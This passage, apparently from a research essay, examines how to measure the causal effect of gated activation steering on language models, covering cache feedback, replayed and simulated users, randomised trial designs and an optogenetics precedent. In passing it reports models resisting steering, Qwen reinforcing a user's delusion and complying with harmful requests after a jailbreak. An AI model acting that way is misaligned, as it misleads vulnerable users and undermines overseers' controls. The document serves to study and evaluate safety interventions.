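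The history must include past steering as well as past scores, because some gates have a memory. For example, a gate may stay on for ten tokens after it fires or stop after three interventions, so past steering directly affects its next decision. According to *Causal Inference*, even random errors in the record of past treatment can produce an apparent effect where none exists. A log that drops some early decisions can therefore make steering appear to have an effect when it has none.

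Two turns with yes-or-no flags give only four sequences of flags to sum over. A gate that reads the score at each of 300 tokens has $2^{300}$ possible sequences (more than $10^{90}$), so most will never occur in any set of records. Analysts then have to fit statistical models of how the score changes at each step, and an error in any of them can bias the result. Weighting methods avoid modelling the scores but have other problems.

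The textbook also describes the g-formula as a simulation that draws a first state, applies the rule, draws the next state given what has happened, and continues this way to the outcome. For a language model, an engineer can carry out most of this simulation by running the model, but the model doesn't supply the user's replies.

### How steering reaches the next decision

Within a single pass through the model, steering at one layer changes what the program reads at the next. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) compares common steering methods to a proportional controller, which corrects an error in proportion to its size. It proves that such corrections leave some error behind if other influences keep disturbing the activation. In a test on a randomly initialised network with 150 layers, the error shrank from layer to layer but levelled off above zero. Something similar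 may happen with capping, because each layer adds its own update after the program has capped the previous one. Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. We would therefore learn little about how much one layer contributes to the combined effect by testing its cap with the others switched off.

**Stored keys and values** carry steering from one token to later ones. At each layer, the model stores a key and a value, both lists of numbers, for every token it has processed. The key helps determine how much later tokens attend to that token, and the value holds the information they take from it. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) describes a steered activation as spreading "vertically" through later layers and "horizontally" into future tokens. If the program steers again at every token, the changes can accumulate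 until they damage the text.

One early change can evidently influence an entire answer. Belitsky and colleagues' method changes the stored keys and values only once, at the end of the prompt. On a set of science questions, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 74.3% to 79.3%, though its accuracy on a mathematics test fell slightly.

Steering can affect the gate's next score through the cache only if the program reads the score at a later layer than the one it steers. Keys and values at a given layer are computed from the activations entering that layer, so steering at layer 20 doesn't change the stored keys and values at layers 1 to 20. A gate that reads its score at layer 7 and steers only at layer 20 therefore can't affect its next score through the cache. Capping can, because it reads and steers at a series of adjacent layers. When the program caps layer 46 at one token, it changes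 the stored keys and values that layer 47 uses at the next token.

**Generated tokens** affect every later score, wherever the program reads it, because the model takes its own text as input. The text can also work against the steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic and found that they sometimes interrupted themselves with remarks such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still on. Llama 3.3 70B did this explicitly in 3.8% of cases, and smaller models did so less often. The on-topic words the model had just written did not fully explain why it stayed on topic, so some of the resistance probably came from its internal state. McKenzie and colleagues warn that models might also resist beneficial steering.

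An engineer can include these three paths by letting the steered model finish its reply. The fourth path runs through the user's next message, which is outside the model.

### Replaying a conversation with the cap on

Lu and colleagues' experiments show why the user matters. They replayed long conversations with the cap on, reusing the messages that a person or another language model had written as the user in the originals. In one conversation, a user became convinced they had discovered a new kind of AI consciousness and mentioned that relatives were worried. Without the cap, Qwen 3 32B told the user "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind", but with it, the model gave more cautious answers and encouraged healthier behaviour.

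This is good evidence that the cap changes how the model responds to those messages. But the user wrote the later messages in response to the uncapped model's encouragement. A user who got cautious answers from the start might have calmed down, argued harder or left. Lu and colleagues report that the replayed conversations still flowed fairly well, but that doesn't show that the user would have sent the same messages to the capped model.

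Let $Y(c, m)$ be the outcome when the cap is on ($c = 1$) or off ($c = 0$) and the user sends messages $m$, and let $M(c)$ be the messages that the user would send in each case. The effect of deploying the cap is then

$$E[Y(1, M(1))] - E[Y(0, M(0))] = \underbrace{E[Y(1, M(0))] - E[Y(0, M(0))]}_{\text{replay}} + \underbrace{E[Y(1, M(1))] - E[Y(1, M(0))]}_{\text{change in the user's messages}}.$$

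A replay measures only the first part. The two-turn example shows how much this can matter if steering at the first turn affects the second flag only by changing what the user writes. The table shows harm when the gate acts at both turns. Without the gate, harm is 35% in every row.

| Effect of first-turn steering on the user | Second turns flagged after it | Actual harm | Harm in a replay |
|---|---|---|---|
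| Calms the user | 20% | 20.5% | 25% |
| None | 50% | 25.0% | 25% |
| Provokes the user | 80% | 29.5% | 25% |

The replay gives 25% every time because it holds fixed the messages through which first-turn steering has its effect. The regression that adjusted for the second flag failed for the same reason. If the gate acted only at the first turn and provoked the user, harm would rise to 42.5%, which is higher than with no gate, but a replay would show no change.

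The user's messages probably matter a lot for capping. In Lu and colleagues' data, the latest message alone explained more than half of the variation in where the next reply fell on the assistant direction. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model close to its assistant role, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience drew it away.

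In another recorded conversation, a jailbreak had Qwen play a broker of inside information. Its projection fell at first, then returned to the ordinary range without any cap while the user asked practical questions about investing. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the rollouts, though it had complied with earlier harmful requests every time.

These patterns suggest that if the messages stay fixed, capping an early reply has little influence on the model's position several turns later. A long replay may therefore be closer to a series of separate one-turn tests than to a test of a long conversation. The patterns don't prove that the messages caused the shifts, since a message also reflects everything said before it.

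### Simulated users

An alternative is to have a second language model play the user and respond to the capped model's replies. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants, works this way. In most of its subject areas, each task fixes the opening question and the assistant's first reply. After that, the simulated user responds freely and can end the conversation. To test a cap, an engineer could start two conversations with the same opening message, one with the cap and one without, and have a simulated user continue each.

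The engineer should judge whole conversations in such a test. When Lu and colleagues plotted persona drift, they averaged the projection at each turn over the conversations that had lasted that long. This is a reasonable way to describe drift in one model, but if a cap made some distressed users leave early, the averages at turn 12 with and without the cap would cover different kinds of users. Conversation length would be a collider, like the second flag. *PersonaChatBench* helps by recording whether a conversation ended naturally, reached the turn limit or broke down because of an error.

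In the g-formula, a simulated user serves as a model of $P(l_2 \mid l_1, a_1)$, so the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of that model. Language models tend to drift out of the user role. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) measured how user-like a simulator's activations were in 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages. The activations became less user-like as the conversations went on, under all four kinds of instructions given to the simulator. Adding demographic details made the simulator more user-like on average but steepened the decline. Simulated users may therefore be least realistic in long conversations, which are the kind capping was designed for.

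*ISE* (2026), which simulates users of computer agents, reports two related problems with the simulator. It drifts into an assistant's style, and it invents facts about the state of the task. Part of the remedy is to tell the simulator to confirm the agent's last action and then make the single most useful next request. This may suit ordinary office tasks, but a simulated user this cooperative would be a poor way to test how people react to being refused.

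Two language models talking to each other may also drift for reasons unrelated to users. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its assigned persona within eight rounds of talking to itself.

To reduce these problems, Lu and colleagues used three models as simulated users and had people read the transcripts. They found the same drift in therapy-like and philosophical conversations with all three simulators, so one simulator's quirks are unlikely to have caused it. But if all three were more agreeable than real people, they would follow a capped model's gentle redirection too readily, and the cap would seem more effective than it is.

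An operator with records of real conversations can check for this by giving the simulator each conversation up to a refusal or a cautious reply, having it write the user's next message, and comparing how often the gate flags the simulated and the real continuations. If real users become more hostile after a refusal and simulated ones don't, the simulation will underestimate how often the gate has to act again. Lu and colleagues also recommend repeating their experiment with human users. Each of those conversations could happen only once, so the researchers would have to choose at random which ones to cap.

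## How can the decision to intervene be randomised?

A random draw removes confounding by indication because it doesn't depend on how risky a conversation is. If a program randomly chooses which conversations to steer, the steered and unsteered groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. The designer still has to choose how often to draw. One draw per conversation tests a whole regime, while repeated draws can test a sequence of treatments or the individual decisions within a regime.

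### One draw per conversation

The simplest trial randomly assigns each conversation to one regime for its whole length, such as capping on or capping off, and compares the average outcomes. Users can react to the replies they get, so the result includes the effect of changes in their messages, which a replay misses. This is the right design for deciding whether to install a gate. If people return for more conversations, the operator should assign each person to a regime once, because a steered conversation on Monday may affect what the user writes on Tuesday.

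Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a trial of this kind with constant steering and no gate. Their vector made Llama 3.1 70B warmer and more eager to form a relationship at positive strengths, and colder at negative ones. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths, and most participants talked to the model every weekday for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The warm versions also raised people's belief that AI is conscious by about 5 points, an effect that did not appear in a parallel trial with only one conversation per person. Re-running the model could not have revealed either result, because the changes took place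 in the users.

The trial also shows that steering is a convenient treatment, because participants can't easily get the other group's treatment by asking the model to change its manner. When Kirk and colleagues simulated users who made such requests, the steered model's style moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while the style of models that had been prompted to adopt a manner moved by about 4 points.

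### A second draw after a poor response

A sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART) randomises patients again depending on how they responded to the first treatment. In the two-stage version that Ghosh and Chakraborty (2018) describe in *Comparison of Dynamic Treatment Regimes with An Ordinal Outcome*, patients first get treatment A or B at random. Those who respond stay on it, and those who don't are randomised again to E or F. This gives four complete regimes, such as "start with A, and switch to E if A fails". *Experimental Manipulations to Test Theory-Driven Mechanisms of Cognitive Behavior Therapy* describes a SMART carried out in families where mothers and children had symptoms of ADHD. The mothers started with either medication or behavioural training, and eight weeks later a second randomisation decided whether they continued as before or added the other treatment.

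A gate could randomly choose between a weak and a strong push at the first flagged turn. If the next turn is flagged too, it could randomly choose between repeating the same push and handing the conversation to a human. This design suits questions about sequences, such as whether starting with a weak push reduces the need for later steering. In the two-turn example, the benefit of acting at the first turn depended on what the gate did at the second, and a SMART directly measures the effects of such combinations.

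A plain average over the conversations that followed a regime can give the wrong harm rate. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing trial designs, works through a SMART with 400 people, half of whom don't respond to their first treatment. Suppose that 200 of 400 conversations start with a weak push. In 100 of them the next turn is unflagged, and 10% of these end in harm. The other 100 are flagged again, and the second draw gives 50 of them a strong push, after which 40% end in harm. Each group is half of the conversations that started weak, so the regime "start weak, then push harder if needed" leads to harm 25% of the time. But a plain average over the 150 conversations that followed this regime gives 20%, because the second draw left out half of those that were flagged again. To correct for this, the analyst has to count each of the 50 conversations that got the strong push twice.

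SMARTs become impractical as the number of decisions grows. *Unveiling Bias in Sequential Decision Making* (David, Cochran and Zayas-Cabán, 2023) points out that four yes-or-no decisions already allow 16 treatment sequences. The more sequences there are, the less data there is for comparing any two of them.

### A draw at every decision point

A micro-randomised trial randomises whether to intervene at each of many decision points, often several times a day, and compares what happens soon afterwards with and without the intervention. Researchers developed the design for phone apps that prompt people to exercise, drink less or stop smoking.

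*The stratified micro-randomized trial design* (Dempsey, Liao and colleagues, 2017) describes the version closest to a gate, in a planned study of people giving up smoking. Sensors would classify each participant as stressed or not every minute for ten hours a day over ten days, giving 6,000 possible decision points. Whenever the participant was available, a random draw with a known probability would determine whether the phone suggested a relaxation exercise. The plan called for an average of 1.5 suggestions a day during stress and 1.5 at other times, so the probability had to be higher in stressed minutes, which are rarer. The stress classification corresponds to the score, and earlier suggestions can change later stress, just as steering can change later scores.

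Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, define the effect of one such decision when the outcome is a yes or a no. For a gate and a harmful next reply, their definition becomes

$$\log \frac{P(\text{harm if the program steers at } t \mid \text{flagged at } t)}{P(\text{harm if it does not steer at } t \mid \text{flagged at } t)}.$$

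In the 1,000-prompt example this is $\log(19.4/38.8) = -0.69$, which means that steering halves the risk. Everything before decision point $t$ happens as it did in the trial, so the effect depends on how often the trial steered at other times. Lin and Qian warn that it doesn't compare steering at every point with never steering. (The next section deals with effects that take several steps to develop.)

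David and colleagues note that SMARTs and micro-randomised trials normally fix the number of decision points in advance. A model's replies, however, vary in length, and steering may itself shorten them. The *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) had a similar difficulty. It made a random draw whenever a psychotherapy student began a practice session, so some students had many more draws than others. The analysis included every session, which gave frequent users more influence on the average. With a gate, a few long and troubled conversations could dominate the result in the same way.

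Dempsey and colleagues' outcome was the share of the following hour that the sensors classified as stressful. Using the projection as the outcome for a gate in the same way would be unwise, because a cap raises the projection by construction, so the score can improve while the text stays as harmful as before. The outcome should come from judging the text.

A trial also fails if the gate misses the moments it was meant to detect. Vinci, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, report on 38 smokers who wore similar sensors. When the software detected a bad mood or smoking, it was supposed to randomly decide whether to send a mindfulness exercise or a motivational message. Despite extensive testing beforehand, the detection didn't work as planned, so the analysis had to use moments when people were calm or not smoking.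 The exercises and messages seemed to improve mood in the second week, but the trial couldn't show whether they help when people are in a bad mood or smoking. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a plan to avoid this problem with a chatbot for chronic pain, by first running an ordinary four-week trial to learn how often the conditions for intervening are met. An operator can learn this more easily by logging the score on live traffic for a week before randomising anything.

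### Turning a fixed gate into an experiment

A gate with a fixed threshold needs only a small change:

1. Read the score and compare it with the threshold as usual.
2. If the prompt is flagged, set the probability of steering to 0.9. If not, set it to 0.
3. Draw a random number, and steer or don't steer accordingly.
4. Log the score, the probability and the decision, then add the judged outcome later.

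Among flagged prompts, the harm rate with steering minus the harm rate without it now estimates the vector's effect on those prompts. Multiplying this difference by the share of prompts that are flagged gives the gate's effect on the harm rate across all prompts. The gate still steers on nine out of ten flagged prompts, so users lose little of its protection.

Logging the probability of intervening is useful even when it is meant to stay fixed, because operators do change settings. Suppose a team uses 0.5 in a quiet week and 0.9 during a wave of attacks. The attack week will then supply a larger share of the steered prompts than of the unsteered ones, so pooling the two weeks brings back confounding by indication. If the log contains the probability, the analyst can compare steered with unsteered prompts at each setting and average the results.

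Users should also not be able to change the decision by asking for a new reply to the same message, which many chat services allow. If each request triggers a fresh draw with a 10% chance of no steering, a user who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one unsteered reply. Worse, persistent users would end up in the unsteered group more often than others. Computing the draw from a secret key and the conversation's identifier avoids both problems by giving every retry the same decision.

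The operator could also steer a small random share of unflagged prompts. The operator would lose some good answers, but this is the only way to learn from live traffic how much harm steering could have prevented on prompts the gate did not flag.

### Stochastic Token Steering

The two existing methods that randomise steering set its probability differently. Stochastic Token Steering, from July 2026, decides independently for each token whether to steer, with a fixed probability $p$. In Eshraghi and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, $p = 0.5$ kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity achieved by steering every token. Making the model express fear or sadness took more frequent steering, and $p = 0.7$ kept over 75% of the full effect.

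Their results for Gemma 2 2B show what a token-level trial would find. The table gives the fall in a classifier's toxicity score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Probability of steering each token | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.122 |
| 0.5 | 0.237 |
| 0.9 | 0.263 |

The first tenth of the tokens does almost half the work. A standard result in probability theory turns this curve into the effect of a single decision. If the program flips $T$ independent coins with probability $p$, and $Y$ is the outcome, then

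$$\frac{d}{dp}\,E_p[Y] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} E_p\big[Y(m_t = 1) - Y(m_t = 0)\big],$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the program steers token $t$. The slope of the curve is the sum of the effects of steering each token, with all the other coins left to chance. Between $p = 0$ and $p = 0.1$, the slope is about 1.2. Spread over 128 tokens, the longest reply that the experiment allowed, steering one more token lowers toxicity by about 0.01. Between $p = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the slope is about 0.07 and the effect per token about 0.0005, although the second figure is imprecise.

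Steering works well in both ranges, but at $p = 0.9$ a single decision hardly matters because steering the neighbouring tokens makes up for skipping one. If a team used a token-level gate to steer each flagged token with probability 0.9 and measured the effect of one draw, it might wrongly conclude that the vector does nothing. Such a gate needs draws that cover more text, such as one draw for the whole reply or for each run of flagged tokens. Eshraghi and colleagues tested a variant that makes one draw per text and applies it to the first 32 or 64 tokens, so its steered and unsteered texts already form a small randomised trial.

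### CLABS

The second method is Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering, or CLABS. It adjusts the coin to the state of the text. At each token it measures alignment, $\hat s_t$, which is the projection onto the wanted direction in standard deviations from its typical value. It then computes

$$e_t = s^* - \hat s_t, \qquad \bar e_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar e_{t-1} + \beta e_t,$$

$$p_t = \mathrm{clip}\big(p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar e_t;\ 0, 1\big),$$

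and steers with probability $p_t$. Here $s^*$ is the target, $e_t$ is the current shortfall and $\bar e_t$ is a running average of recent shortfalls. The clip replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. By default the target is 0.75, $\kappa_p$ is 1, and $\kappa_i$ and $\beta$ are both 0.2, which makes the running average cover roughly the last five tokens. Eshraghi and colleagues tune $p_0$ so that the gate steers a chosen share of tokens, called the budget. Suppose $p_0$ is −0.4, the current shortfall is 0.7 and the running average is 0.5. The probability of steering is then $-0.4 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.4$.

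CLABS was compared with several other gates using the same budget, vector and strength. The share of tokens steered stayed within 0.04 of the target for every gate, so any difference in the results comes from which tokens each gate selected. At the smallest budgets, CLABS and a simple threshold on the current alignment changed the text two to three times as much as random steering did. The gap closed as the budget grew, because at large budgets every gate steers nearly every token. A separate test on Gemma 2 2B removed parts of CLABS while holding the budget at half the tokens.

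| What sets the probability | Fall in toxicity | Perplexity (8.4 unsteered) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (constant) | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Running average only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current shortfall only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both | 0.24 | 8.6 |

The first row shows random treatment at the same rate, the baseline that Imai and Li recommend. Choosing the tokens well doubles the reduction in toxicity and harms fluency less. The benefit of adding the running average to the current shortfall is less certain, because the difference of 0.03 is not much larger than the variation between the three random seeds (about 0.02).

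These comparisons show that the choice of tokens matters. The individual draws could also show at which tokens steering has its effect. The text influences the decision to steer only through the probability $p_t$, and the rest is chance. Among tokens with $p_t = 0.3$, the program steers a random three in ten, so an analyst can compare what follows the steered tokens with what follows the others. To combine tokens with different probabilities, the analyst weights each steered token by $1/p_t$ and each unsteered one by $1/(1-p_t)$. This requires saving two numbers per token, both of which the program already computes.

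The clip limits such an analysis because it leaves the decision to chance only within a window one standard deviation wide. In the example above, with the running average at 0.5, steering is certain when the current shortfall is above 1.3 and impossible when it is below 0.3. If alignment follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, and we ignore the running average, at most 38% of tokens fall inside such a window. At a budget of 10%, the share is about 17%, and the program never steers most of the remaining tokens. Positivity fails for all tokens outside the window, including those furthest from the target, where the effect of steering is of most interest. Clipping to 0.05 and 0.95 would restore positivity but lead to a few badly placed interventions.

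The draws could also fill a gap in the theory behind CLABS. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that the feedback loop is stable if alignment responds to steering in a simple linear way,

$$\hat s_{t+1} - b = \phi\,(\hat s_t - b) + g\,m_t + \text{noise},$$

where $b$ is the level to which alignment returns without steering, $\phi$ measures how much of any departure from that level carries over to the next token, and $g$ is the effect of steering on the next token's alignment. With the default settings, their condition for stability reduces to $g \le \phi$. But the appendix gives no estimate of either number, so it remains unknown whether the published settings meet the condition. It even contains a remark that each intervention "lowers the alignment" that later decisions respond to, although the theory assumes that steering raises it. (This is probably a slip, as the rest of the sentence makes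 sense only if alignment rises.) Comparing the next token's alignment after steered and unsteered tokens with the same $p_t$ would give $g$ directly.

### How many prompts does a trial need?

Suppose the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. With harm rates $r_0$ without steering and $r_1$ with it, and their average $\bar r$, the number of prompts in each of two equal groups is

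$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar r(1-\bar r)} + 0.84\sqrt{r_0(1-r_0) + r_1(1-r_1)}\Big)^2}{(r_0 - r_1)^2}.$$

In the 1,000-prompt example, steering lowers harm among flagged prompts from 38.8% to 19.4%, and detecting this takes about 85 flagged prompts per group. If all prompts are randomised between "gate on" and "gate off" instead, the difference to detect is a fall from 6.9% to 4.5%, which takes about 1,430 prompts per group. This second design requires judging 17 times as many replies, most of them to prompts that the gate doesn't steer. It needs only about twice as much traffic, though. One prompt in eight is flagged, so the first design needs 1,360 prompts to obtain 170 flagged ones, compared with 2,860 prompts for the second.

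Equal groups are the most efficient choice, but they leave half of the flagged prompts unsteered. The next table shows what happens if the program steers more often.

| Probability of steering | Flagged prompts needed | Left unsteered | Extra harmful replies | Total prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 170 | 85 | 16.5 | 1,360 |
| 0.90 | 430 | 43 | 8.3 | 3,440 |
| 0.95 | 800 | 40 | 7.8 | 6,400 |

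Raising the probability to 0.9 makes the trial two and a half times as long but halves the harm it causes. Raising it to 0.95 nearly doubles the length and prevents almost no more harm, because the trial still needs about 40 unsteered replies to measure the harm rate without steering. A probability near 0.9 is therefore a sensible compromise for this gate.

These figures assume one draw per prompt and prompts from different users. Trials with repeated draws need a calculation that accounts for the dependence between draws, and Lin and Qian provide one that also covers several strengths of treatment. Detecting effects on rare harms remains impractical. If steering halved a harm that occurs in one flagged prompt in 10,000, the same formula gives a sample size of about 470,000 flagged prompts per group.

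### Is it safe to withhold a safeguard at random?

The obvious objection is that these designs switch off a safeguard for some of the prompts that seem to need it most. In the example, steering with probability 0.9 allows about 2.4 extra harmful replies per 1,000 prompts.

However, an operator who has never tested a gate on live traffic doesn't know whether it protects anyone. CAST's collapse on mathematics problems shows that a gate can do serious damage on unfamiliar inputs, and without a trial that damage could go unnoticed for as long as the gate runs. Doctors likewise accept random assignment when they don't know which treatment is better.

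The comparison with medicine is weaker when it comes to consent. Kirk and colleagues had ethical approval and informed consent, and gave participants a button to report harm and end the session. These measures protect participants, but if a model tells a participant how to hurt someone else, that person never agreed to the trial. Steering should therefore always be on, rather than randomised, for requests about weapons or violence and for prompts that suggest the user is suicidal. Micro-randomised trials already exclude some moments. For example, Vinci and colleagues' software held back its messages while a participant was driving. The result then applies only to the prompts that were randomised.

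For those prompts, the safest way to reduce the risk is to run the trial in a **sandbox**, with recorded prompts or simulated users, though the trial then can't measure how real people react.

Another option is to **randomise the strength**, so that every flagged prompt gets steering at either the normal strength or a weaker one. Medical trials often compare two active treatments for similar reasons. But comparing two strengths doesn't show what would happen without steering, and the effect may not change linearly with strength. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found the model most engaging at strength 0.5 and less so at 1.

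The operator could also randomise only in **borderline cases**. With a threshold of 0.5, the program might always steer above 0.6, never steer below 0.4, and toss a coin in between. Compared with the old gate, this withholds steering from some prompts that score above 0.5 and adds it to some that score below. This is a good way to decide whether to move the threshold, but it gives no information about prompts with the highest scores.

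The most useful protection is probably a second safeguard behind the gate, such as a filter that checks each reply before the user sees it. Vinci and colleagues similarly gave every participant nicotine replacement and counselling, regardless of the draws. The researchers judge the reply as the model wrote it, while the user gets only what passes the filter. If the filter catches 90% of harmful replies, only 0.8 of the 8.3 extra ones in the table reach users. Blocking a reply changes the rest of the conversation, so a trial behind a filter can measure the effect of steering on the next reply but not on the turns that would have followed it. The operator should also check that the filter doesn't tend to miss the same replies that steering would have prevented, since users who drew "no steering" would then have little protection.

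## What did these methods find in brain-stimulation experiments?

Neuroscientists already randomise interventions that depend on a subject's state. In optogenetics, they genetically modify certain neurons to produce a light-sensitive protein, then switch those neurons on or off by shining a laser into the brain. A closed-loop experiment fires the laser only when the animal's behaviour or brain activity meets a condition, much as a gate steers a model only when the score meets a condition. One reason to do this is that the effect of stimulation can depend on what the brain is doing at the time, according to *Temporal Basis Function Models for Closed-Loop Neural Stimulation* (2025).

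*Causal Inference in the Closed-Loop* (Levis, Loewinger and Pereira, 2024), the conference version of Loewinger and colleagues' work on optogenetics, treats a closed-loop experiment as a long series of small randomised trials. Their reanalysis of a well-known mouse study is the closest worked precedent for a trial of a gate.

### The mouse experiment

In *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023) studied whether a brief burst of dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards, makes a mouse repeat what it was just doing. They filmed each mouse as it wandered around an empty arena in the dark. Software sorted its movements into 37 common types, such as rearing and grooming, which typically lasted about 0.4 seconds. Levis and colleagues call these types poses.

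The experiment had six target poses. For each one, a mouse spent two half-hour sessions in the arena without stimulation, and two more on another day with it. On the stimulation day, each time the software detected the target pose, it decided at random, with 75% probability, whether to deliver a quarter-second pulse of light that released dopamine. Twelve control mice got the same pulses but lacked the light-sensitive protein, so any effect on them had to come from something else, such as the laser heating the brain.

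Averaged over the six targets, the stimulated mice increased their use of the target pose more than the controls (p = 0.002), and the increase outlasted the stimulation. The response varied a lot, and only nine mice counted as "learners", meaning their increase was larger than any control's.

In the vocabulary of gates, the target pose is the flagged state, the pulse is the steering vector and 0.75 is the propensity.

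### Opportunities over several trials

Lin and Qian define an excursion effect that allows for delay. It compares one treatment, followed by none for several decision points, with no treatment over the same period. This shows how long the effect of a single treatment lasts, but not whether two treatments close together have a larger effect than one.

Levis and colleagues extend the idea to sequences. They divide the recording into trials, one for each unbroken pose, and call a mouse available on a trial if the laser has some chance of firing under the design. Each step of a sequence follows one of the two rules that such data can support: never fire, or fire whenever the mouse is available.

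Their simulation shows what these sequences measure. The simulated animal is available on half of all trials, and the laser fires on a random half of those. A pulse raises the chance that the animal is available on the next trial from 40% to 80%. The outcome is measured at the end of the second of two trials. It rises by 0.25 if the animal was available on the first trial, by another 2 if the laser fired on that trial, by 1.75 if the animal was available on the second trial, and by another 0.5 if the laser fired on that one.

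| Trials on which the laser may fire | Available on the second trial | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 0.825 |
| Second only | 40% | 1.025 |
| First only | 60% | 2.175 |
| Both | 60% | 2.475 |

An opportunity on the first trial adds 1.35. Of this, 1.0 is the direct effect of the pulse, which is delivered only in the half of cases where the animal is available. The other 0.35 comes from making the animal available more often on the second trial, and ordinary adjustment for availability would remove it. Opportunities on both trials add 1.65, slightly more than the sum of their separate effects (1.55), because the first pulse makes it possible to deliver the second more often.

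### Looking back over a short window

Two trials give four sequences of rules, but 3,600 trials give $2^{3600}$, far too many to compare. A history-restricted marginal structural model avoids this problem. "History-restricted" means that the sequences cover only the last few trials, while everything earlier happens as it did in the experiment. "Marginal structural" means that the model describes average potential outcomes under different treatment sequences, rather than the recorded outcomes.

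For a window of three trials with at most one opportunity, the model for one group of mice is

$$\log \frac{P(Y(d) = 1)}{P(Y(d) = 0)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s_1 + \beta_2 s_2 + \beta_3 s_3.$$

Here $Y(d)$ is 1 if the mouse would adopt the target pose soon after the window under the sequence $d$. $s_1$ is 1 if the laser may fire on the last trial of the window under $d$, and $s_2$ and $s_3$ are defined the same way for the middle and first trials. If $\beta_1$ is large and $\beta_3$ is near zero, the effect fades within three trials. If $\beta_3$ is larger than $\beta_1$, the effect takes time to develop.

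The analyst fits the model to the stretches of the record that happen to match each sequence, giving more weight to stretches whose laser draws were less likely. The experiment's design sets these probabilities, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate them. If the true pattern is more complicated than the formula, the coefficients describe the closest approximation of that form. Levis and colleagues report that the computation takes about ten seconds on an ordinary laptop for more than 100,000 trials.

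A short-window effect depends on how often treatment occurs at other times, as does the effect of a single draw in a micro-randomised trial. For a gate, an effect measured while the program steers 90% of flagged turns may not hold if the operator lowers that rate to 50%.

### Bias and confidence intervals in simulations

Levis and colleagues tested the method on simulated experiments with 6 to 100 animals and 10 to 500 trials each. Since they had chosen the true effects, they could check the estimates against them. The estimates were somewhat biased in small samples, but the bias shrank as the data grew.

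With few animals, the usual formulas can make confidence intervals too narrow. In the small experiments, a standard correction called HC3, which allows for the influence of individual animals, produced intervals that contained the true effect about 95% of the time, as they should. With many animals, every type of interval tested did so. These results support the method when the recorded probabilities are right, but they don't show how it performs when those probabilities are wrong.

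Another of their examples explains how the usual comparison between groups can miss a strong effect. Suppose control animals show some behaviour on 70% of trials, and the laser may fire only during that behaviour. In treated animals, a pulse cuts the chance of the behaviour on the next trial to 20%. If the program fires on 80% of available trials, the behaviour settles at 50% of trials and the laser fires on 40%. Let the outcome be 1 point for the behaviour on each of the last two trials, plus half a point for each pulse that affected the animal. The group averages are then

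$$\text{control: } 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, \qquad \text{treated: } 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5\,(0.4 + 0.4) = 1.4.$$

The averages are identical, although the laser changes both the behaviour and the outcome. But the short-window analysis shows that an opportunity on the latest trial, after none on the trial before, raises the treated animals' outcome by 0.35. A gate could produce the same cancellation if steering improved the current reply but kept the score low, so that the program steered less often later.

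### What the reanalysis found

The reanalysis covered 28 stimulated mice and 12 controls, with an average of about 3,600 trials per mouse. Eight of the stimulated mice had a different light-sensitive protein and were not part of the original comparison. Levis and colleagues analysed each target pose separately and in several ways.

| Comparison | Poses with a significant effect |
|---|---|
| Change in total use of the pose, stimulated mice against controls | 0 of 6 |
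| One pulse when available, stimulated mice against controls | 1 of 6 |
| One opportunity in a three-trial window, stimulated mice against controls | 5 of 6 |
| One to three opportunities in a five-trial window, stimulated mice only | 4 of 6 |

The first row shows the usual group comparison. Its result doesn't contradict the original finding, because Markowitz and colleagues combined all six poses, which makes a modest effect easier to detect. Levis and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the pose-by-pose comparison on the original team's processed data.

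In the third row, the outcome was whether the mouse adopted the target pose two trials after the window ended. The same pose can't occur on two consecutive trials, so this was the earliest the pose could return if the mouse was available on the window's last trial. For five of the six poses, the effect was significant for at least one of the three positions in the window. Three positions and six poses make 18 tests, so some would probably be significant by chance. If the laser did nothing and the tests were independent, we would expect about one pose to show an effect. Windows of up to seven trials gave similar results.

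The fourth row shows a dose response in the stimulated mice, where more opportunities within the last five trials generally led to more use of the target pose. One pose had a significant effect in the opposite direction. For two poses, the effect was larger in mice that had used the pose often before any stimulation.

The second row shows results from an older method, which measures the effect of one pulse among available trials only. Because this differs from the effect of an opportunity, the older method's fewer significant results don't show that it is worse. The simulations are better evidence for the new method.

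### Why do the signs disagree?

The original study found that dopamine made mice use the target poses more. But the significant effects in the third row of the table are negative. Compared with controls, an opportunity for stimulation made the stimulated mice less likely to return to the pose. The dose response in the fourth row, however, is mostly positive.

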